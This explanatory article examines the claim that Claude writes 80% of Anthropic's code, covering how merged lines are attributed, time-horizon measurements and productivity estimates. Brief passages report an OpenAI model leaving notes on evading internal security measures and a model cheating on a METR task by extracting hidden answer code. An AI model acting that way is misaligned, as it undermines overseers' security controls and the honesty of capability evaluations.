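# The report that 80% of Claude's codebase is written by AI

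## What the November 2026 reports said and what the words mean

Claude is a family of large language models (AI systems that read and produce text) that the American company Anthropic develops and sells. Anthropic needs a lot of software to train, run and sell its models, and during 2025 and 2026 its engineers had Claude write more and more of it. Claude therefore now writes much of the code used to make its own later versions.

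On 5 November 2026 Cybernews, a security and technology news site, published *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (Walsh, 2026). The article's summary begins "80% of Claude's codebase is reportedly AI-written". In the same line, Cybernews links the figure to fears of AI self-improvement, says that AI agents are testing their safeguards, and mentions warnings from experts.

Anthropic had published the number itself, although "reportedly" makes it sound like hearsay. It appeared in *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that the company's Anthropic Institute released on 4 June 2026. They reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase.

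Cybernews's November sentence differed from Favaro and Clark's June sentence in three ways. It described the whole codebase rather than the code being added to it, called the codebase Claude's rather than Anthropic's, and left out the figure's date, so a measurement from May seemed current.

The remark about safeguards concerns whether AI respects its limits, which is a separate question from how much code it writes. AI agents did get past their limits in 2026. Schlak (2026), writing in the German magazine Der Spiegel, retells a Reuters report that a model at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had left notes on how future versions could get around internal security measures. But a company could have or avoid such an incident whether AI wrote all of its code or none of it.

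### How a line of code gets into a codebase

A codebase is all the source code an organisation keeps for its software. Source code is text that gives a computer instructions in a programming language, and programmers usually measure it in lines. At an AI company, the codebase includes the programs that train the models, the programs that run them on thousands of chips and send the answers to users, and products such as a website or phone app.

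Many people work on a codebase at once, so engineers propose changes instead of editing the shared version directly. Suppose the export button in an app has stopped working. An engineer makes a private copy of the code, finds the fault, and changes a few lines. She then opens a pull request, a proposal that lists exactly which lines she wants to add and remove. Automated tests run on the proposed version, and a reviewer reads the changes and may send them back. If the tests pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request, which means accepting the changes into the shared codebase, where everyone else's work will build on them.

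Anthropic counted only lines merged to production, the software that is in use. This leaves out a lot of code, such as scripts that engineers use once and delete, and code written to try out ideas that fail. Anthropic's method of attributing the merged lines to Claude also has gaps that probably make the figure too low.

A coding agent is an AI model that does the engineer's part of this job in a loop. With earlier chatbots, a programmer asked for a snippet and pasted it into a file by hand. An agent given the broken export button searches the files itself, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, with little human input between steps. Anthropic released its own agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. When Anthropic counts a line as Claude's, usually a person still set the task and looked over the result but didn't type the code.

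### Merged code and the whole codebase

The share of new code that AI writes can differ from its share of the whole codebase, which also includes older code. A hypothetical company shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose a company's codebase has 10 million lines, of which AI wrote 3 million, or 30%. This quarter its engineers merge another 1 million lines, 80% of them written by AI, and delete nothing. The codebase now has 11 million lines, of which AI wrote 3.8 million, or about 35%. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI writes 80% of the company's new code, but 80% would be more than double AI's share of the whole codebase.

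If the company keeps going at the same 80%, then after *m* million merged lines the AI-written share of the whole is

(3 + 0.8*m*) / (10 + *m*).

The AI-written share of the codebase passes one half only after about 6.7 million new lines. After 10 million, when the codebase has doubled, it is 55%. It approaches 80% but never reaches it, because the 7 million old human-written lines are still there.

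Programmers delete code all the time, which can also change the AI share of the whole codebase. If the 1 million new lines replace 1 million lines that people wrote, the AI share rises to 38%. If they replace 1 million older AI lines, it falls to 28%, even though AI wrote four-fifths of the new code that quarter.

AI has probably written a smaller share of Anthropic's whole codebase than of the code merged in May 2026, though how much smaller is unclear. Anthropic puts the AI-written share of merged code in the low single digits before Claude Code's launch, so people wrote almost all the code that survives from the company's first four years. The share for the whole codebase must then be lower if the share of merged code rose more or less steadily after the launch, unless engineers have deleted human-written code much faster than the rest. But the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times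 as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and at that rate recent code soon outweighs old code. The AI-written share of the whole codebase could well be over half. Calculating it would require the size of the codebase and the rate of deletion, and the paper gives neither.

### Anthropic's code and Claude

Within a day of the paper's release, coverage began to describe the code as Claude's instead of Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) stayed close to the original, referring to code merged into the company's codebase. On the same day, 5 June, The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, although the article itself has the right wording. Four days later, Ghosh (2026) went further in the headline of an article for the Indian technology site Trak.in, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. The text of that article also correctly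 describes new production code.

Claude is a language model, which consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. A training process sets these numbers, and no person or AI writes them. "Claude's codebase" is a natural enough shorthand, but it suggests that Claude is a program made of lines of code, most of them written by an AI.

Training has two stages, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains; he is Anthropic's chief science officer. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous quantity of text and tries to predict it piece by piece. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program checks how much probability the correct one received. The usual penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the right word a probability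 of one in ten, the loss is about 2.3, and if it gave it one in two, about 0.7. The program then calculates, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it a little would have made the loss smaller, and nudges it that way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight).

The program repeats this a huge number of times, and the loss falls. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Kaplan's examples of what models learn in this stage include solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless.

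People or AI agents write the program that runs Claude, but someone could read every line of it without learning why Claude answers a particular question the way it does, because the answer depends on the weights. So the 80% figure for merged code cannot mean that Claude wrote 80% of Claude.

The code still affects what Claude becomes. A fault in the training program can spoil a model, and a faster program lets the company train on more text with the same chips. Claude already works on this part of the software. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate and it found the setting responsible. The paper doesn't give a breakdown of the 80% between code of this kind and, say, the code for a settings page. Training code matters much more for self-improvement, but a line of either counts equally toward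 the 80%.

### A figure for May, read in November

The figure was about six months old when Cybernews ran its summary. The share had gone from the low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months, so it may have been higher by November, but nobody can tell how much higher from the May figure.

A larger number also circulated. The Decoder, an AI news site, put "over 90%" in the headline of its article on the June paper and gave 80% for production code in the text. Both numbers come from Anthropic. The higher one is an estimate by the company's leaders that includes scripts and experimental code.

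*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September, proposes that the public track three things: how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It does not include the share of merged code. The result that made the news was that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is far below 80% because leading a piece of research requires much more of a model than writing the code for it.

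A second 80% figure dates from the same day as the Cybernews article. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed that estimate, not the code share, in a long commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. A reader who saw both figures in the same week could easily think that one confirmed the other, but neither does, because METR's figure is a share of a speed-up and the June figure is a share of lines of code.

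### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same.

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea in the 2000s and 2010s.

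Writers disagree a little about how much human involvement the term allows. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark's version, in which each Claude is built by the one before it "without human involvement". Scientific American's report on the same paper describes systems that do this with little human input. A laboratory where a few people still approve each new model would meet Scientific American's description but not Clark's.

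Recursive self-improvement had not happened by June 2026 under either description. Anthropic said that it was not there yet, and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. The page that carries Walsh's article has the heading "AI builds its own successors", which uses the present tense for something the June paper treated as a possible future.

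The AI-written share of merged code is weak evidence on this point, because writing code is only part of making a better model. Anthropic divides the work into engineering, which means writing the code, setting up the machinery and overseeing the training, and research, which means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. If AI wrote all of a company's code and people made all the research decisions, the AI-written share would be 100%, but the company would not have recursive self-improvement, because its models could not produce a successor without those people. In June Anthropic said that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still well behind them at research decisions such as choosing which goals to pursue.

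## February 2025 to May 2026: how Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code

At the start of 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. The models improved a great deal in that time, and engineers went from copying a chatbot's suggestions to giving Claude whole tasks.

### A side project in the terminal

Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that Claude Code began as a side project of Boris Cherny, who then worked in an experimental division of Anthropic. The tool runs in a terminal, a window where programmers type commands. In November 2024, two months after the first prototype, Cherny's team gave it to their colleagues. The Pixel Pioneers' *How Claude Code is built* (2025) reports that about 20% of the engineering department used it on the first day and 50% by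 the fifth, and that employees argued over whether to release it or keep it for themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

Half of Anthropic's engineers had tried the tool about three months before the public preview, yet Claude's share of merged code was still in the low single digits, most likely because the agent couldn't do much yet. In a December 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Cherny recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write terminal commands without mishandling special characters and had worked for seconds or minutes at a time.

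Anthropic divides its history by how people used the models. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves, and then they also began pasting in snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they had agents that edited files and sometimes wrote whole ones. By mid-2026 the agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents.

### What happens in an agent session

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a test by itself. Claude Code is an ordinary program that does these things for it. The program sends the model the engineer's request and a list of available actions, such as searching the files, editing one or running a command. When the model's reply specifies an action, the program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a reply that specifies no action.

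Suppose the export button from the earlier example produces an empty file, and an engineer types one sentence asking Claude to fix it. A session might go like this:

1. The model asks for a search for the word "export", and the program returns six file names.
2. The model asks to read the two likeliest files. In one of them, the button's code looks for a date under a name that somebody changed last month.
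3. The model has the program put in the new name and run the app's tests.
4. One test fails. The error message points to a second place that still uses the old name.
5. The model corrects that line and has the tests run again, and they pass.
6. The model writes a new test, which exports a file and checks that it isn't empty. It runs the test and opens a pull request for the engineer to read.

Being able to run the code matters so much because an agent that sees its errors can finish many jobs even if its first attempt is often wrong. Suppose each attempt at a fix has a 50% chance of working, and the model can try again whenever a test fails. Its chance of success is 50% with one try and 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, with four. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model that has misunderstood a problem may misunderstand it again. Passing the tests also shows only that the code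 does what the tests check.

Diagnosing the training crash at Anthropic was a larger task of the same kind. Given little more than some text and access to the computing cluster, Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two or three days of work.

To delegate, an agent needs only one more action on its list: starting another agent with written instructions and reading what it reports back.

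### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025, a few weeks after Claude Code's preview, Amodei said in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant everyone's code, he was wrong. That autumn The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is rough evidence, but both figures are far below 90%. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the data-science startup Julius AI, said he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see and click.

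Amodei defended the forecast as a statement about Anthropic. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* omitted this qualification.

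Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed the claim in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Based on private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public statements, he believed that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and something like 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that run once.

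Greenblatt's 50% is an estimate based on private conversations that readers can't check, but it agrees well with what Anthropic published later. A straight line from about 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026 passes through roughly 44% in October.

Greenblatt also scored the forecast. He took "three to six months" to mean a best guess of four and a half, and estimated that Amodei had implied about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing it. Greenblatt had expected a miss and thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. A one-bit lead means giving twice as much probability to what happened, which here would be 70% against Amodei's 35%.

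Greenblatt guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's published figure for merged code was "more than 80%". That is probably an undercount, so the real share may have reached 90% by then, but Anthropic hadn't shown that it had.

Greenblatt also complained that Amodei's offhand remarks were a poor source for such a figure. If Anthropic thought the share important, he wrote, it should publish the figure somewhere more credible and explain exactly how it had measured it. The June 2026 paper, which included a footnote on method, did much of what he asked.

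### From half to four-fifths

Cherny had stopped writing code by hand before the end of 2025. In the December post, he said he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days and that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written every line. In February he said on Lenny's Podcast (*Head of Claude Code*, 2026) that he hadn't edited a line himself since November. By June, at a Fortune conference (2026), he was describing Claude Code as "100% written by Claude Code."

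Those 259 pull requests added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so a month of work lengthened the codebase by only 2,000 lines. When programmers replace code that quickly, AI's share of the whole product soon catches up with its share of new code. Anthropic may well replace code in its older software more slowly.

Cherny built Claude Code, though, so he is not a typical user. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic's engineers in general as no longer writing the code behind their products. In March, Cherny gave a lower number for the company, telling The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026) that Claude Code wrote something like 80% of the code at Anthropic on average. Twelve months earlier, Amodei had said AI might soon be writing essentially all of it.

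The same month, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cited a TIME magazine report that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code used in developing Anthropic's future models. The June paper gives no breakdown, so TIME's range is the closest thing to a separate figure for this kind of code, but it is wide enough to look more like a guess than a count.

Some of the rise in AI's share of the code may have come from enthusiasm for using it. Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's staff had reasons to use AI as much as possible, to learn how to get the most from it and to test their own product. AI also makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Either would raise that share without a matching gain in useful work.

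### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure of how much the models themselves improved is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and times them. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task took a person. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve can be written as

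chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The true value of *b* differs from model to model.

The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people METR timed were new to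 each project, so someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 tasks of about 12 hours a year after that. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years means doubling about every three months. Across all companies, METR's 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019, and Anthropic now puts the pace at roughly every four months.

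The early part of that climb was probably easier than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Much of the increase from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 was in this easier range, and the increase from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 was above it.

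The individual horizons are also less certain than the trend. The June paper gives Sonnet 3.7 a horizon of 90 minutes, while METR's original study gave it 50, as emptysqua.re reports. METR has since added tasks and corrected an error, which may explain some of the difference. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 hours to 28.

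Long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. In May it added Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task the model had extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In November METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, but it relied mainly on a test of training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

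On 20 November METR released an updated time-horizon plot with much longer tasks, alongside a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement.

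Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons are a poor guide to real work. He converts scores on a broad index of benchmarks into a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes, at 80% reliability. Part of the gap arises because he is comparing the best model from any company with OpenAI's. When Naam compares like with like, the benchmark horizon is still 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports, and 41 times as long as Google's. He has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail, and he addresses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

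Even with a steep discount of that kind, Claude could write most of Anthropic's code, because an ordinary pull request is a small job. Cherny's averaged about 150 added lines. An agent that reliably does small jobs can write most of a company's code if engineers keep giving it more of them. With longer horizons, engineers can hand over more at a time.

### What other companies count

Google and Microsoft gave much lower figures around the start of this period, but they were counting different things. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. This is fairly close to Anthropic's measure. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories, which store its codebase. Taken literally,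 his figure includes decades of old code, so AI's share of Microsoft's new code at the time would have been higher. Both figures are too old to compare with Anthropic's 80% in May 2026.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has projected that AI will generate 95% of all code within five years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. His forecast covers the whole industry, as did Amodei's, which did not come true.

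Nolan reported in January 2026 that an engineer at OpenAI, like Cherny, had AI write 100% of his code. That is the highest figure from OpenAI, but it is for one person, and the company average could be far lower, as it was at Anthropic.

Some startups had passed 80% before Anthropic did. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the companies in its Winter 2025 group. A company a few months old has almost no old code, so AI's share of its new code is nearly the same as AI's share of its whole codebase.

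## June 2026: how Anthropic counted the 80%

The 80% is a fraction:

AI-written share = (lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude) / (all lines merged to production).

Anthropic defines the 80% figure in a footnote to the June paper. It is Claude's share of all merged lines, whoever or whatever produced them. A line counts as Claude's only if the company has some evidence that Claude wrote it, so lines that Claude wrote without leaving a usable record count only toward the total.

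"As of May 2026" could mean the whole month or a few days at the end of it. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it counts a line that a person and Claude both worked on.

### Why Anthropic's leaders could say 90%

In the same footnote, Anthropic explains why its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more. One reason is that the attribution pipeline, the software that traces merged lines back to Claude, has gaps. Another is that the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code, which no person typed either. For example, when an engineer adds an outside library to a project, a tool may write a file, sometimes thousands of lines long, that lists the exact version of everything the library depends on.

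Suppose a company merges 1,000,000 lines in a month:

| Who or what produced the lines | Lines |
|---|---|
| Claude, with a record | 820,000 |
| Claude, but the pipeline missed it | 30,000 |
| Other tools, automatically | 70,000 |
| People, by typing | 80,000 |

The company would report 82%, but Claude wrote 850,000 lines, or 85%. To compare how much Claude and people wrote, we should leave out the automatic lines, which makes Claude's share 850,000 of 930,000, or 91%.

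Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of the fifth of merged code not attributed to Claude, but a rough estimate is possible. The typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, so a fifth of the new amount is 1.6 times everything they merged then. If people had typed all of that fifth, they would have been writing more code by hand than before they had agents, which is hard to believe of a company where one employee hadn't written any in about five months. Most of it was therefore probably generated automatically or written by Claude but missed by the count. If engineers still typed half as much as in 2024, their lines would be about 6% of the total, and Claude would have written roughly 93% of what it and the engineers wrote. This estimate treats the typical engineer as the average one, but it suggests that 90% could be right even for merged code.

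The leaders were also counting scripts and experiments. If the invented month included another 1,000,000 lines of that kind, 97% of them by Claude, Claude's share of all lines would be 1,820,000 of 2,000,000. That is 91% again, this time with the automatic lines included. Someone who hears "over 90%" can't tell which calculation the speaker has in mind.

A wide enough definition would make the share almost meaningless. When Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged Amodei's forecast, he excluded code that models write during reinforcement learning and material that AI generates to train other models. A company that counted all of this could probably report nearly 100% whatever its engineers did.

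By November, Anthropic had published its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, and a newer figure was available. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), published on a French IT news site on 27 October, gave 90% in its headline and again described the code as Claude's. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated brief on a Chinese financial news site, reported that an amended filing put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at more than 90% in September. The brief came out on 5 November, the same day as the Cybernews article.

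If "contributions" means lines merged to production, the share of those lines written by AI rose by up to ten points between May and September. If the term also covers scripts, that share may have changed much less.

### Labels and logs

Finished code looks much the same whoever typed it, so a company has to collect evidence of authorship while people work.

The simplest evidence is a label in the commits, the bundles of changes in which programmers save their work. By default, Claude Code adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author, and anyone with access can later search the history and count the labeled commits. barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* describes a programmer doing this for a pilot group. The count came to 65%, but the author put the real share closer to 80% because some engineers had worked entirely with Claude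 Code and then made the commit by hand, out of habit, which left the label off. Users can also turn the label off in the settings.

A label applies to the whole commit, so it can't show how much of the work Claude did. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* is an unofficial draft of guidance for open-source contributors. It distinguishes the person who created the work from another who "contributed meaningfully" to it, but neither tag includes the proportion each contributed.

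Logs allow a finer count. Anthropic offers business customers a dashboard that compares records of Claude Code sessions with merged code, and in *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* it says that it counts a line as assisted only when it has high confidence. Anthropic's documentation for the dashboard explains how the matching works:

1. When someone merges a pull request, the program extracts the lines that the request added.
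2. It looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it.
3. It evens out trivial differences, such as extra spaces, capital letters and the style of quotation marks, and compares the added lines with what Claude produced.
4. It counts the matching lines and the total. It skips blank lines, lines that contain only a bracket, and files that it recognises as auto-generated.

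For the invented month, this dashboard would show 88%, because it drops the 70,000 automatic lines and divides 820,000 by 930,000. Anthropic's own figure must come from a somewhat different count, since its unattributed lines include auto-generated code. But the customer dashboard shows the kinds of Claude-written code a pipeline can miss. If an engineer writes something with Claude in January and merges it in March, the session is too old to match, so Claude gets no credit. Claude also gets no credit for work done through the API, which lets other programs use the model.

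The dashboard also shows the share of pull requests that contain at least one line written with Claude Code. This can differ greatly from the share of lines written with Claude Code. If a team merges ten pull requests of 100 lines each, and Claude wrote one line in each, the share is 100% when counted by pull request and 1% when counted by line.

### Lines with two authors

Matching works best on code that Claude wrote and nobody edited afterwards. The dashboard stops counting code as Claude's when a person's rewrite differs from the original by more than 20%. Suppose Claude writes a check that lets a customer place an order if the quantity is less than the stock. An engineer notices that it should be less than or equal to, and adds one character. Her change is far smaller than 20%, so the line still counts as Claude's even though she found the bug. If she had kept Claude's logic but reworded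 the code by more than 20%, it would no longer have counted as Claude's.

Claude also edits code that people wrote. Programs that compare two versions of a codebase usually work line by line, so a line with one changed character appears as one line removed and one added. If Claude renames a variable that occurs in 20 lines of an old function, the pull request contains 20 new lines by Claude, even though the function does exactly what it did before. Moving a function from one file to another can have the same effect on hundreds of lines. Counting these lines as Claude's would make Anthropic's figure too high, but Anthropic's footnote covers only errors that make it too low. This error could matter at Anthropic, where Claude does a lot of long-postponed cleanup.

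Lines written by both AI and a person can be counted separately. Pkg Stats' *ai-attribution*, a page about a free tool for programmers, shows a sample commit with 142 lines by AI, 38 by a person and 4 mixed. The tool reports this as 77% AI, which is 142 out of 184, so it includes the mixed lines in the total but not in the AI share. Counting them as AI lines would raise the share to 79%. The choice makes little difference with four mixed lines, but it could largely determine the share on a team that reworks most of Claude's drafts.

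### What a share of lines leaves out

Greenblatt calls the share of merged lines written by AI a poor measure of automation because nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in engineers' speed. He still thinks it is worth tracking because it is easier to measure than speed.

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, looked at a trial from early 2025 that randomly allowed or barred AI on open-source programming tasks. Among the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI, the tasks where AI was allowed added about 1.83 times as many lines, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. If Claude uses 1.83 times as many lines as a person in the invented month, its 850,000 lines do the work of about 464,000 lines by a person, and its share of what it and people wrote falls from 91% to 85%. Even at 2.57, the share is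 still about 81%. Adjusting for the extra lines matters much more for a count of total output, which it could cut nearly in half.

Adjusting for difficulty could change the percentage more. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* reports Amodei as saying that if Claude writes 90% of the code, engineers can concentrate on the hardest 10%. For example, Claude might make nine routine 100-line changes that would each take a person an hour, while an engineer spends 20 hours on a 20-line fix. Claude would then have written 98% of the lines but done 31% of the work, measured in human hours. A company could also publish its AI's share of the work if it estimated how long a sample of its pull requests would have taken a person.

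Kwa gives an example of the low-value code that Greenblatt mentioned. People at METR now have AI write programs that they would never have written by hand, such as one that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. If somebody merges that program into production, its lines count as much as any others. Anthropic could take a random sample of merged changes and ask engineers which ones they would have made without Claude, and how much they would miss the rest.

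Code that doesn't last can also inflate the share. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines that stay for years, while Claude writes 100 lines and replaces them three times. Claude has written 400 of the 500 merged lines, or 80%, but only half of the 200 that survive. Git AI, which sells a competing tracker, complains that Claude Code's dashboard can't show how long AI code lasts or how much of it programmers later rewrite. Anthropic's documentation confirms that the dashboard's count of accepted lines doesn't subtract lines that are deleted later. The missing measure is the percentage of lines still in use after, say, 90 days, given separately for Claude and for people.

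The share is also the same whether an engineer dictated every function or typed a one-sentence request. To study how much people delegate, Anthropic built a classifier that sorts Claude Code sessions by how far people left the decisions to Claude, and also looked at how many actions they handed over. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week, so staff are probably responsible for a lot of output that they haven't read in full.

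Anthropic's figure doesn't separate training code from product code, which could hide a big difference. Suppose 100,000 of the million lines in the invented month are training code. Claude could have written 28% of the training code and 88% of everything else, or all of the training code and 80% of everything else. Either way, the total is 820,000 lines and the company would report 82%. People would still write most of the software that produces new models in the first case, but none of it in the second. Anthropic could show which case it is closer to by publishing Claude's share for each part of its codebase. That shouldn't require much new data, because a system that traces merged lines back to Claude will normally also record which files they are in.

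## June 2026: whether eight times the code means eight times the work

Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, after staying level for four years. The rise is more direct evidence of increased productivity than the share of code written by AI, which doesn't measure how much work gets done. But Anthropic itself called the rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

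Two outside researchers estimated the true gain that year. Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 times in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and Kwa put it at about 2.5 times in July.

### The eightfold figure

Kwa puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The paper came out on 4 June, so the last figure covers only part of a quarter. If the trend continued, output was above 10 times the old level by the end of June.

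Favaro and Clark compare engineers' average output with 2021 to 2025 in the introduction, but the typical engineer's output with 2024 in the body. The choice of years matters little. If output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the earlier level, then eight times 2024 is about 7.3 times the five-year average. The choice between "average" and "typical" could matter a lot more. If nine engineers on a team of ten merge three times as much code as before and the tenth, who runs dozens of agents, merges 53 times as much, the average increase is eightfold, but the typical engineer merges three times as much.

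The average also depends on how many people it includes. Anthropic counts everyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so a salesperson who merges one small fix lowers the average for a year. Agents make such fixes easier, and if they have led more people to contribute occasionally, the eightfold figure would be too low. It would be too high if many occasional contributors had stopped coding, but Kwa thinks that is unlikely.

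Anthropic's main caveat is that lines of code measure quantity over quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which partly answers the suspicion that engineers pad their code to look busy, but Claude may still pad it. With Kwa's factor of 1.83 for AI's extra lines, eight times the lines is only about 4.4 times the working code. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he has the impression that the models behind the later rise are not much wordier than earlier ones.

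Code output also grew outside Anthropic. According to a footnote in the June paper, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The weekly figure works out to about 14 billion a year, or about 14 times the 2025 total, but programmers surely didn't become 14 times as productive.

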